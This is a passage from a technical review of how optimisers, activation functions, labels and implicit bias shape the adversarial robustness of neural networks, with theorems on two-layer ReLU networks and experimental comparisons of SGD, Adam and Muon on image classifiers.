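The margin theorems depend on the weights growing without limit, which weight decay prevents. Soudry and colleagues note that with a fixed penalty on the size of the weights, the solution with the lowest total loss is generally not a maximum-margin solution, and approaches one only as the penalty shrinks to zero. With realistic amounts of weight decay, the solution is a compromise between the loss and the penalty, and every training example can influence it, even those far from the boundary.

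The architecture matters as much as any of these. Faghri and colleagues analysed a two-layer convolutional network with no nonlinear units, trained with the same gradient descent as a plain linear model. Both models compute a linear function of the input, but the plain model best withstands l2 perturbations, while the convolutional network best withstands perturbations whose strength is limited at each frequency. The implicit bias acts on the weights, and the architecture determines which functions can be computed with small weights, so the functions an optimiser favours depend on the network.

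Large language models are even further from meeting the proofs' conditions. Bias terms and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, usually break homogeneity. The data in the main training run are also not separable, because the same words can continue in more than one way, so no setting of the weights can predict every continuation with certainty. Fine-tuning comes closer, since the model can often fit all the examples, but it starts from weights that already contain most of what the model has learned and usually stops after a few passes. The theorems identify a real mechanism by which the optimiser selects among solutions, and they give its direction exactly for linear models, but they do not predict which optimiser will give a more robust large language model.

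## Proofs that a network can generalise well and still be easy to fool

Gradient flow favours networks whose scores are large for the size of their weights. In a network with a hidden layer, this can put the decision boundary very near the training examples. Researchers have proved that this happens on some simple kinds of data, even though a far more robust network fits the same examples.

### Small weights and a nearby boundary

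*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates the problem with two networks that fit the same d training examples. Example xᵢ has d input numbers, with √d in position i and zeros elsewhere. Half of the examples are labelled +1 and half −1. Each network has one hidden ReLU unit per example, and it adds that unit's output if the example's label is +1 and subtracts it if the label is −1.

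- In the network with thresholds, unit j computes ReLU(2xⱼ·x/d − 1). It outputs 1 on its own example. On every other example the quantity inside the ReLU is −1, so the unit is off, and only a large change to the input can switch it on.
- In the network without thresholds, unit j computes ReLU(xⱼ·x/d). It also outputs 1 on its own example, but on every other example the quantity inside the ReLU is exactly 0, so a tiny change can switch it on.

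Both networks give every example a score of 1. The network without thresholds does so with smaller weights, so it has the larger normalised margin, but it is much easier to fool. An attacker can take an example with label +1 and add 4/d times the sum of all the examples with label −1. This switches on d/2 negative units, each with an output of 4/d. Together they subtract 2, so the network's output falls from 1 to −1. The l2 length of this change is 2√2, or about 2.8, whatever the dimension. The network with thresholds withstands every l2 perturbation shorter than √d/2, which is 50 when d = 10,000.

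This is only an illustration, since training need not find either network. Vardi and colleagues then proved a similar weakness for all KKT points, the only directions in which gradient flow can settle. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained on m nearly orthogonal inputs of length √d. It requires m to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. A single vector z, a multiple of the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training set, changes the predicted class of every training example when it is subtracted from those labelled +1 and added to the others. The l2 length of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)), where c is the share of examples in the smaller class, yet a network with one unit per example would withstand perturbations of length proportional to √d.

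The theorem covers robustness only on the training examples, and it requires fewer examples than dimensions. Vardi and colleagues also tested larger datasets with random inputs and random labels, using up to d^1.5 examples, or about 32,000 in 1,000 dimensions. They trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. A single perturbation, much shorter than √d, then flipped the predicted label of every example on or close to the margin. In the smallest datasets every example was on the margin, and in the rest at least 92% were on or close to it. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so there was no pattern for the networks to generalise.

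### Clusters that a network classifies correctly

Frei, Vardi and colleagues, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), studied generalisation and robustness on the same data. Their examples come from k clusters. Each cluster has a centre μⱼ of length √d and a label yⱼ that all its members share. An example is its cluster's centre plus random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ of at most 1 in every coordinate. The centres must be nearly at right angles, and there must not be too many of them:

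k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10

Here p is the largest absolute inner product between two centres. If the centres point in random directions and σ = 1, k can grow roughly as √d. If they are exactly orthogonal and σ = 1/√d, it can grow roughly as d. But with σ = 1, the constants in the theorems require about 1.4 million dimensions even for two orthogonal clusters, so the theorems are best read as describing what happens as d becomes very large.

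Frei and colleagues chose clusters that are far apart because they wanted data on which an accurate classifier could also be robust. If examples with opposite labels lay close together, no classifier could be both, and the failure would not be due to the optimiser.

The generalisation theorem requires at least k ln²(d) training examples, about 8,500 for 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions. With high probability over the choice of training set, every KKT point then classifies almost all new examples correctly, provided d is large enough. This number is close to the smallest possible, since no method can learn the label of a cluster with no training examples. The result holds for any network width, so even a network with far more weights than examples generalises. The theorem also sets an upper limit on the number of examples, which grows faster than any power of d. In an enormous sample, some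 examples would fall in clusters with the opposite label and act as mislabelled data.

The networks generalise because the weights at a KKT point are sums of training inputs. A new example has a large inner product with training examples from its own cluster and a small one with the rest. Frei and colleagues show that all clusters contribute similar amounts to the weights, so the new example's own cluster dominates the network's output and gives that output the right sign.

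The non-robustness theorem applies to the same networks. Let c now be the share of clusters with the rarer label. There is a vector z, a multiple of the sum of yⱼμⱼ over all clusters, such that subtracting yz from a new example with label y changes the predicted class with probability close to 1. The l2 length of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)), so it shrinks towards zero relative to √d as the number of clusters k grows.

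A more robust two-layer network exists for the same data, but gradient flow does not produce it. The robust network's unit for cluster j computes ReLU(4μⱼ·x/d − 2), so it responds only to that cluster. The network also classifies nearly all new examples correctly, and it withstands l2 perturbations of up to √d/8. When the noise is small (σ = 1/√d), even copying the label of the nearest training example is accurate and robust to perturbations proportional to √d, which are much larger than those that fool the trained network.

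### One hundred clusters in ten thousand dimensions

Frei and colleagues explain the weakness with a linear classifier that averages the clusters. Its weights are

w = (1/d)(y₁μ₁ + … + yₖμₖ)

Suppose d = 10,000 and there are k = 100 exactly orthogonal centres of length 100, with 50 clusters for each label. At the centre of a cluster with label y, the classifier's output is y, because the other 99 centres contribute nothing. The weight vector has length √(k/d) = 0.1, so the l2 distance from a centre to the decision boundary is 1/0.1 = 10, or √(d/k).

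To move an example with label +1 to the decision boundary, an attacker subtracts 1% of every centre with label +1 and adds 1% of every centre with label −1. Each of these 100 changes lowers the output by 0.01, and together they bring it to zero. The example loses only 1% of its own cluster's centre, and the other 99 clusters account for almost all of the drop in output.

A classifier that picks the nearest centre doesn't add up small changes in this way. Two centres are √(2d) ≈ 141 apart, so the attacker has to move the example √(d/2) ≈ 71 to reach the midpoint between its centre and one with the opposite label. With 400 clusters instead of 100, the averaging classifier would fail after a move of 5, while the midpoint would still be 71 away.

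The distance of 10 grows with d and shrinks with k as in the theorem, but the theorem does not give the number. With c = 1/2, its bound is 20 times an unspecified constant. The theorem guarantees its robust network a radius of only √d/8, or 12.5 here, so at this size the guarantees alone would not establish a large gap between the two networks. It also assumes extremely tight clusters, which here means σ below about 0.0024. The difficult part of the proof is showing that a trained ReLU network, though not linear, is sensitive to changes in the directions of all k clusters, as the linear classifier is.

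### Why the same perturbation works on every input and network

The vector z depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, not on the example under attack, the width of the network or its starting weights. This is possible because the KKT conditions impose a pattern on every hidden unit.

A unit is positive if the network adds its output and negative if the network subtracts it. At a KKT point, a positive unit's weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, with coefficients that are positive or zero for examples labelled +1 and negative or zero for examples labelled −1. For a negative unit, the signs are reversed. Each training input has a large inner product with itself and, in the setting of Vardi and colleagues, small inner products with the others. The sum of yᵢxᵢ therefore points in roughly the same direction as the weights of every positive unit and against the weights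 of every negative one.

Subtracting z from an example with label +1 cannot raise the output of any positive unit, and it raises the input to every negative unit. Some of the negative units' inputs may start below zero, where a ReLU does not respond. Vardi and colleagues bound how far below zero these inputs can be, so a short first part of the move brings them all up to zero. The rest of the move increases the amount that the negative units subtract from the network's output, until that output changes sign.

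Researchers have seen both effects in practice. A "universal" perturbation fools one network on many images, and perturbations made for one network often "transfer" to others. In the setting of these theorems, retraining from a new random seed or adding up the outputs of several trained networks gives no protection against z.

Changing the optimiser might help, but these theorems don't show whether it would. They use the KKT conditions for the l2 norm, whereas the corresponding results for Adam and Muon involve other norms, under which the weights need not be sums of training inputs. Switching from gradient descent to sign descent makes no difference in at least one case, where each cluster centre lies along its own coordinate axis, the data have no noise, and a linear classifier starts from zero. Every centre then has the same effect on its own weight, so each method changes all the relevant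 weights by equal amounts, and both end at the averaging classifier.

### Feature averaging and finer labels

The KKT results describe the limit of infinitely long training and do not show what the hidden units learn during training. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that if a ReLU network starts from very small weights, its units turn towards the average of all the cluster centres in a class. Early in training, the weights stay small and mostly change direction. Every cluster that activates a unit pulls on it with equal strength, however well the unit is aligned with that cluster, so the unit tends to settle in a direction between them.

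*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves this for ordinary gradient descent with small steps. After a finite number of steps, every positive unit points almost exactly along the sum of the centres with label +1, and every negative unit along the sum of those with label −1, so the network behaves as if it had two units, however many it has. It classifies almost every new example correctly, but a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k) fools it almost every time.

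The proof fixes the output weights, so only the hidden layer learns, and it assumes exactly orthogonal centres. It also requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which for ten clusters means ten billion dimensions, ignoring constant factors. The averaging does not seem to need so many dimensions, since Li and colleagues observed it in an experiment with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

They then kept the optimiser and inputs the same but changed the labels, so that the network learned which of the k clusters an example came from instead of whether it was positive or negative. To classify an example as positive or negative, they added up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracted those of the negative ones. They proved that each hidden unit aligns with a single cluster under this training, and that the resulting classifier withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d.

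Finer labels do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues constructed a network in which the unit for each cluster points towards that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. It names the clusters correctly with almost no loss, but a perturbation proportional to √(d/k) still flips its two-class answer. When trained with k labels, gradient descent reaches a robust solution instead of this network because of its implicit bias, which leads to a fragile solution when there are only two labels.

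Li and colleagues also tested finer labels on real images. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained one deep network on the two group labels and another on the ten original labels. They then tested how well both networks could tell the two groups apart under l2 attacks of increasing size. The network trained on ten labels kept more of its accuracy, and the same was true for telling odd from even handwritten digits. This fits the theory, but ten labels also give a network more information about every image, so it might be more robust for reasons other than avoiding feature averaging.

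### Changing the activation instead of the optimiser

Min and Vidal showed how to avoid averaging without finer labels. They replaced the ReLU with a "polynomial ReLU", which computes

ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU's output multiplied by cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. A larger p therefore weakens the response to inputs that point in a different direction from the weights.

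In the example with 100 clusters, a unit that points at the average of the 50 centres in its class has a cosine of 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 with each of them. With p = 3, its response to each centre is only a fiftieth of an ordinary ReLU's, whereas a unit that points straight at one centre responds to it as strongly as an ordinary ReLU would. The same factor affects how units learn. The cluster closest in direction to a unit has the largest effect on its updates, so the unit turns further towards that cluster and the others lose influence.

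Their 2024 paper proved that the classifier they expected training to find is robust, but left open whether training finds it. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that it does for p > 2, when the clusters are tight enough. It also proved that no classifier can do much better. If the cluster centres have length √d, an attacker who can move inputs by √(d/2) can make any classifier err on a share of them at least as large as the smaller class's share of the clusters, which is half in the 100-cluster example. The distance of 71 to the midpoint is therefore the limit there, and gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU comes close to it without adversarial training (training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss).

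The proof uses squared error instead of a classification loss, and gradient flow instead of finite steps. It also requires very small starting weights and, for each cluster, at least one unit that starts clearly closer to that cluster than to any other. Random starting weights in high dimensions do not meet that last condition, although in Min and Vidal's experiments training from random weights still found the robust classifier. In another experiment, with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a polynomial ReLU network with p = 3 was much more robust than two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks, a network with tanh activation, and a linear classifier.

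Min and Vidal also tested the idea on real images by training two-layer networks with Adam to tell odd from even handwritten digits. A larger p gave more robustness to l∞ perturbations and slightly higher ordinary accuracy. But the hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the mechanism in the theory does not fully explain the gain. The experiment also shows that the activation can matter when the optimiser is not plain gradient descent.

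Together with the results on finer labels, this suggests that gradient flow is not inherently biased towards fragile networks. Its bias can help or harm robustness, depending on the activation function, the labels and the starting weights.

### How long the best margin can take to reach

Even when the implicit bias leads towards the most robust solution, training may take too long to reach it in practice. In Smorodinsky and colleagues' two-unit network, the best decision boundary is at 0, which gives both training points a margin of 1. They proved that for almost all starting weights that already classify both points well enough, the gap between the margin and 1 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.

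The boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where w and b are the weight and bias of each unit. The difference b₂ − b₁ settles at a value that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero, so the boundary can approach 0 only if the weights in the denominator grow without limit. But the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores rise, so the weights grow only logarithmically with the number of steps.

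Suppose the weights start at w₁ = 2.5 and w₂ = −0.5, both biases start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.05. Following the update rule gives approximately these positions:

| Training steps | Distance of the boundary from 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 2 billion | 0.05 |
| 10⁴⁴ | 0.01 |

The boundary starts in the best possible position because the biases are zero. Training first moves it away from that position, even as the loss falls, and then moves it back extremely slowly. After t steps, halving the remaining distance takes roughly t² steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues also proved a lower bound on this distance for a range of starting weights, which shows that the delay is not confined to the limit of very long training.

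In practice, though, a boundary 0.10 from the best position still has 90% of the largest possible margin, and this network gets there in 100,000 steps. These starting weights are also worse than most. Of 10,000 simulated runs from random weights, 2,368 reached a low loss, and b₂ − b₁ settled 1 or more away from zero, as it does here, in only about a tenth of those. The result means that longer training cannot reach the last few per cent of the margin, but it does not show that trained networks generally have small margins.

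Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, because they can contain this small network, but have not proved it. Methods that increase the step size as the loss falls reach the best margin much sooner in linear models, but in a ReLU network such large steps can overshoot and permanently switch units off. In the setting of Li and colleagues, feature averaging appears without such a long wait, after a number of steps proportional to 1/η.

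### Other explanations of adversarial examples

The cluster theorems attribute adversarial examples to the solution that training selects. Other explanations attribute them to the data or the size of the network, and several of these explanations can be true at once.

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) analysed a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that can arise from the data alone. Suppose each input contains one strong number, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak numbers, each of which averages 0.04 times the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The sign of the weak numbers' sum matches the label 99.997% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak number by 0.08 against the label reverses its average, and the sum then almost always gives the wrong label. This l∞ attack is too small to flip the strong number, but a classifier that uses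 only the strong number is right just 95% of the time. A classifier with much more than 95% accuracy has to follow the weak numbers when they disagree with the strong one, so it must be vulnerable to the attack, whichever optimiser trained it.

This cannot explain the vulnerability in the cluster theorems, because Frei and colleagues constructed a network that is both accurate and robust on the same data. A real dataset could limit how robust an accurate classifier can be, and the optimiser could also leave the network well short of that limit.

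According to Frei and colleagues' summary, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) show that, under certain assumptions, a network with too few parameters cannot both fit its training data and have an output that changes slowly with its input. A small network that fits its data would then be fragile whichever optimiser trained it. This is compatible with the cluster theorems, which hold at every width, because extra parameters may be necessary for a robust network to exist but do not ensure that training finds one.

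A newer explanation, proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), is that networks are easy to fool because they represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different features then overlap, so an attacker can activate many features slightly and their overlaps add up to a large change in another feature. In small models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally made the models more vulnerable to l2 perturbations, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a larger image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly and could not vary it directly.

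Superposition and feature averaging both allow many small changes to add up, but they have different causes. Superposition arises when there are more features than dimensions. In the cluster theorems there are fewer clusters than dimensions, and the network can have as many units as one likes, so it could store every cluster separately, but training still merges them. A shortage of space may explain fragility in some networks, but it isn't necessary for a network to be fragile.

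The explanation that fits best with the cluster theorems comes from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who attribute adversarial examples to features that predict the label well but are easy to disturb. In their best-known experiment, summarised by Gorton and Lewis, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them as that class and trained a network on them. The network learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

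In the cluster data, the average direction is such a feature. It predicts the label of almost every new example, but moving the input by about √(d/k) reverses its prediction. Ilyas and colleagues describe the kind of feature a fragile network uses, and the cluster theorems show how training can produce a network that relies on such features even when more robust ones exist. Li and colleagues conjecture that something similar happens with real images, where a network may combine many local features, each fairly robust by itself, into one that predicts well but is easy to disturb.

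## Image classifiers trained with different optimisers

Experimenters can directly measure how much the optimiser matters for image classifiers, which proofs about simplified networks cannot settle for the networks people use. They train the same network with several optimisers, then compare accuracy on ordinary, noisy and attacked images. The first such comparisons looked only at ordinary test accuracy, and their results depended heavily on tuning.

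### The dispute over test accuracy

Adam and its relatives are called adaptive methods because they adjust the step size for each weight according to its past gradients. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), Wilson and colleagues argued that these methods generalise worse than SGD. Besides experiments on deep networks, they constructed a problem for a linear model in which every method fits the training data, but the adaptive methods fail on new examples. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, with +1 more common, and the following inputs:

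- one number equal to the label
- two numbers that are always 1
- "private" inputs, which are 1 for this example and 0 for all others. An example has one of these if its label is +1 and five if it is −1.

Suppose 60 of 100 training examples have label +1, and the model is trained with squared error, starting from zero weights. At first the gradient is 100 times larger for the label input than for a private input. Gradient descent therefore puts most of the weight on the label input, whose final weight is 0.97. The trained model outputs 0.99 for a new positive example and −0.94 for a new negative one.

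Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so every weight grows at the same rate and ends at 0.25 or −0.25. These weights fit the training data exactly. But a new example's private inputs have no trained weights, so only the label input and the two constant inputs affect the output. The output is 0.75 for positive examples and 0.25 for negative ones, so the model classifies every new example as positive.

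*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows that in this problem the SGD solution is also more robust to l2 and l∞ perturbations. In the example with 100 training examples, an l2 perturbation can shift the adaptive model's output about four times as far as the gradient-descent model's, and an l∞ perturbation about 17 times as far. An attacker can perturb all 263 inputs over which the adaptive model spreads its weight.

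Later experiments weakened the general claim that adaptive methods reach lower test accuracy than SGD. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) tuned all the settings of each method and found that adaptive methods never did worse than SGD with momentum. This is expected because Adam with a large ε behaves much like SGD with momentum, so a thorough search over Adam's settings includes some that nearly reproduce it. Part of Adam's earlier disadvantage also came from the way it handled weight decay, which AdamW corrected.

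### Similar test accuracy, different robustness

In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) asked whether networks with similar test accuracy also have similar robustness. They compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), Caltech101 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). RMSProp is a forerunner of Adam that rescales gradients in the same way but doesn't average them over time. For each optimiser, they tried a wide range of learning rates and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. In each case, they averaged the results of three networks trained from different starting weights.

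On the ordinary test images, Adam beat SGD on six of the seven datasets, usually by less than a percentage point. The largest gap between SGD and either adaptive method was 3 points, on Caltech101, where RMSProp did best. Ma and colleagues then added random Gaussian noise to the test images, or attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. The table gives the accuracy on two of the datasets.

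| Test images | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unchanged | 90.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise of variance 0.007 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 attack of size 0.2 | 37.6 | 29.6 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ attack of size 2/255 | 21.3 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Imagenette, unchanged | 89.4 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Imagenette, Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 | 84.8 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
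| Imagenette, l2 attack of size 0.5 | 70.7 | 65.3 | 62.3 |
| Imagenette, l∞ attack of size 1/255 | 47.2 | 39.4 | 38.4 |

Ma and colleagues tested three strengths of each perturbation. At the weakest, an adaptive method sometimes matched or slightly beat SGD, for example on MNIST with faint noise. At the two higher strengths, SGD gave the best accuracy on every dataset and for every kind of perturbation. Ma and colleagues report the same pattern for recordings of short spoken words and for transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

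The two adaptive methods, Adam and RMSProp, were sometimes vulnerable to different perturbations. On Caltech101, noise of variance 0.05 reduced Adam's accuracy to 20%, compared with 51% for RMSProp and 58% for SGD. An l2 attack of size 1 instead hurt RMSProp most, reducing its accuracy to 11%, compared with 44% for Adam and 47% for SGD. Both adaptive methods rescale the gradient, so rescaling alone cannot explain this difference.

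The networks trained with SGD were still easy to fool. Networks trained with each of the three optimisers had less than 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adversarial changes of l∞ size 4/255, which are too small for most people to notice.

*Training Neural Networks with Optimal Double-Bayesian Learning* (2026) later found a similar difference for noisy images. Networks trained with SGD made fewer errors on noisy test data than networks trained with Adam in four tasks: recognising digits, classifying tuberculosis, outlining lungs and detecting malaria cells. The gap grew with the amount of noise in almost all cases. The experiment did not include adversarial attacks.

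### Frequencies that the training data barely use

Ma and colleagues looked for the cause in the frequencies of the images. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from smooth gradations of brightness (low frequencies) to fine checkerboards (high frequencies). In natural images, the low frequencies have most of the energy (the sum of the waves' squared amplitudes).

They first removed wave patterns from the training images and tested the resulting networks on unmodified images. Removing more than half of the patterns, either those with the highest frequencies or those with the least energy, hardly changed test accuracy, so the networks did not need these patterns to classify the images. The training loss therefore gives little reason to prefer one set of weights for these patterns over another, and the optimiser has more influence on those weights.

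If so, the choice of optimiser should matter most when something disturbs the patterns that networks don't need. To test this, Ma and colleagues divided the wave patterns into ten bands, from low to high frequency, with the same number of patterns in each. They added Gaussian noise to one band of the test images at a time. Noise in the lowest band lowered the accuracy of all the networks by similar amounts. As the noise moved to higher bands, its effect on the SGD networks quickly fell towards zero, but the networks trained with Adam and RMSProp remained sensitive. On CIFAR-100, these networks were highly vulnerable to noise in the sixth to eighth bands.

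This experiment shows where the networks differ, but not how the optimiser causes the difference. To investigate that, Ma and colleagues used a linear model with three inputs and data in which one of the three frequencies never occurs. The weight on the missing frequency does not affect the training loss, but if it is nonzero, an attacker can change the output by adding that frequency to the input. Among the solutions that fit perfectly, the expected squared error under the worst l2 perturbation of size e is proportional to e²‖w‖₂², so the most robust solution gives the missing frequency no weight.

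Gradient descent never changes the weight on a pattern that is absent from the data, because the gradient has no component along that pattern. Sign descent does change it, because taking signs can create such a component. Suppose the pattern is (1, −2, 1) and the gradient is (3, 1, −1). Their inner product is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so a gradient-descent step does not change the pattern's weight. The signs of the gradient are (1, 1, −1), and their inner product with the pattern is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so a sign-descent step does. Nothing in the loss later reverses this change, because the data never contain the pattern.

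Ma and colleagues proved that the sign-descent solution is less robust to l2 perturbations in this setting. In their numerical example, its error under attack was 14.6% higher than with gradient descent. They assume that the higher of the two frequencies present has less than a third of the lower one's energy, and under that assumption their approximate formula never gives a ratio between the two errors above about 1.33. This effect is modest compared with some of the gaps in real networks. It might be larger for real images, which have thousands of frequencies, but the proof covers only three.

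Gradient descent does not find the most robust solution either, unless the weights start at zero, because it keeps whatever random weight the missing frequency had at the start. With many missing frequencies, these leftover weights can add up to a serious weakness.

### How far a network's output can move

Ma and colleagues also computed an upper bound on each trained network's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. They did this by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers. Networks trained with SGD had the lowest bound on all seven datasets. On MNIST, the bounds were 3.8 for SGD, 5.8 for Adam and 6.2 for RMSProp.

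The bound does not reliably predict the size of the robustness gap. On CIFAR-100, SGD's bound was only about 3% below those of the other two methods (40.4, against 41.9 and 41.7), yet its average accuracy on perturbed images was 8 to 10 points higher. On Imagenette, Adam had a higher bound than RMSProp but was slightly more robust. One reason is that the true constant may be far below the bound. Another is that a network whose scores separate the classes by a wide margin can tolerate larger changes in its output.

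These experiments compare particular training recipes as well as optimisers. Ma and colleagues used SGD without momentum or weight decay, and turned off batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Engineers usually use all three when they train image classifiers. Ma and colleagues also randomly altered the training images only by flipping them. They suggest that weight decay, for example in AdamW, might make adaptive methods more robust.

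They also did not test l1 attacks, the kind against which the dual-norm argument would lead us to expect Adam to do best.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training does not aim at robustness, so any robustness it produces is a side effect. Adversarial training aims at it directly, by solving

minimise over w: the average over training examples of max loss(w; x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ e

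At each step of adversarial training, an attack algorithm searches for the perturbation of each image in the batch that most increases the loss. The optimiser then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The search usually takes several gradient steps on each image, which makes adversarial training much slower than ordinary training.

Changing the training objective affects robustness far more than choosing between SGD and Adam. An adversarially trained network can keep over 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l∞ attacks of size 8/255, twice the size that reduced the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' networks to almost zero. However, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images by several percentage points.

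One might expect the optimiser to stop mattering once the loss rewards robustness. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, show why it can still matter. For a linear model, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, and the exponential loss on one example becomes

exp(−y(w·x) + e‖w‖\*)

where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the attack, which is the l1 norm for l∞ attacks. The loss now contains an explicit penalty on the weights, but the optimiser keeps its own preference as well. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that steepest descent with very small steps tends to the direction that solves

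minimise ‖w‖ + λ‖w‖\*, subject to a score of at least 1 on every training example

Here ‖w‖ is the norm that defines the optimiser, and λ grows with the size of the attack. With l∞ attacks, gradient descent therefore balances a small l2 norm against a small l1 norm. Coordinate descent is already biased towards a small l1 norm, so its bias matches the attack. The theorem requires data that some linear model can classify correctly under every allowed perturbation.

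Gradient descent and coordinate descent then both classify all training examples robustly, but they can differ on new ones. In simulations with 512 inputs, they generalised about equally well after ordinary training. After adversarial training on small datasets, the gap between training and test accuracy under l∞ attacks was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. This difference disappears at the largest attack size the data allow, where only one solution remains. Matching the optimiser to the attack does not always help. When the true rule uses most of the inputs but each example has only a few nonzero ones, a preference for a small l2 norm can work better even against l∞ attacks.

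Deep networks do not always follow the ranking suggested by the linear results. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart, using 250 images and l∞ perturbations of size 0.2. Sign descent and gradient descent both reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images. On attacked test images, sign descent was 4.1 percentage points more accurate, averaged over three seeds, although it would be the worst match for l∞ attacks in a linear model. With convolutional networks and all ten digits, gradient descent did better, and its lead grew with larger attacks or smaller training sets. The optimiser matters more when robust training is harder, but which optimiser is better can depend on the architecture.

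### Muon in adversarial training

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Muon's success in training large models carries over to robustness. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD, AdamW and Muon. Three were convolutional networks (PreActResNet-18 and two much larger WideResNets), and two were vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L), which process an image as a sequence of patches.

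In the main comparison, each batch of training images contained either l∞ perturbations of size 8/255 or l1 perturbations of size 12. Yan and colleagues then tested the networks with l∞, l1 and l2 attacks. They report accuracy under the union of the attacks, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all three.

They evaluated two versions of each network. The "best" version was a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, chosen for its l∞ robustness on a small validation set. The "last" version was the network at the end of training, after 100 passes over the data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under the union of attacks, with the best version first.

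| Network | SGD | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 40.37 / 35.07 | 39.27 / 37.83 | 36.53 / 32.38 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 37.74 / 31.36 | 37.89 / 37.09 | 37.15 / 34.99 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 36.51 / 33.26 | 39.15 / 11.10 | 34.65 / 34.63 |
| ViT-B | 29.62 / 24.80 | 27.03 / 19.15 | 12.02 / 13.53 |
| ViT-L | 32.50 / 26.64 | 28.18 / 21.64 | 11.23 / 10.59 |

On PreActResNet-18, SGD had a small lead at the best checkpoint, but Muon led at the end of training. Muon was also more accurate on unmodified images by then, at 84.8% compared with 81.2% for SGD and 70.0% for AdamW. On WideResNet-34-10, the best checkpoints were almost equal. Muon had a clearer lead on WideResNet-34-20, but lost it by the end of training because its accuracy under l1 attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. SGD did best on both transformers, where AdamW hardly learned to classify. Its best ViT-L checkpoint got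 only 26.5% of unmodified images right.

The drop between the best and last checkpoints is called robust overfitting. Late in training, accuracy on attacked test images falls even though the network keeps improving on attacked training images. Muon does not prevent this, but it does make progress sooner. On PreActResNet-18, it reached about 40% accuracy under the union of attacks within 10 to 15 passes, when SGD was still at 25% to 35%. An engineer limited to a short training run might therefore prefer Muon.

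When Yan and colleagues trained against l∞ attacks alone, Muon did better than SGD and AdamW against those attacks on both WideResNets. On the smaller one, the best checkpoints classified 46.7% of images correctly under l∞ attack with Muon, 44.1% with SGD and 42.5% with AdamW. Under l1 attacks, the same networks classified only 4.9%, 8.0% and 4.4% correctly. Whichever optimiser is used, a network is therefore robust mainly to the perturbations it was trained on.

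SGD was the most robust optimiser on ImageNet, where Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each optimiser and tested it on 2,000 images. At the best checkpoint, accuracy under the union of attacks was 20.2% for SGD, 16.2% for Muon and 2.5% for AdamW. By the end of training, it was 7.8% for SGD, 2.5% for Muon and 6.4% for AdamW. SGD worked with an initial learning rate of 1.0, while the other two needed 0.0001. Yan and colleagues conclude that Muon needs more tuning at this scale, and they don't treat the result as conclusive evidence against it.

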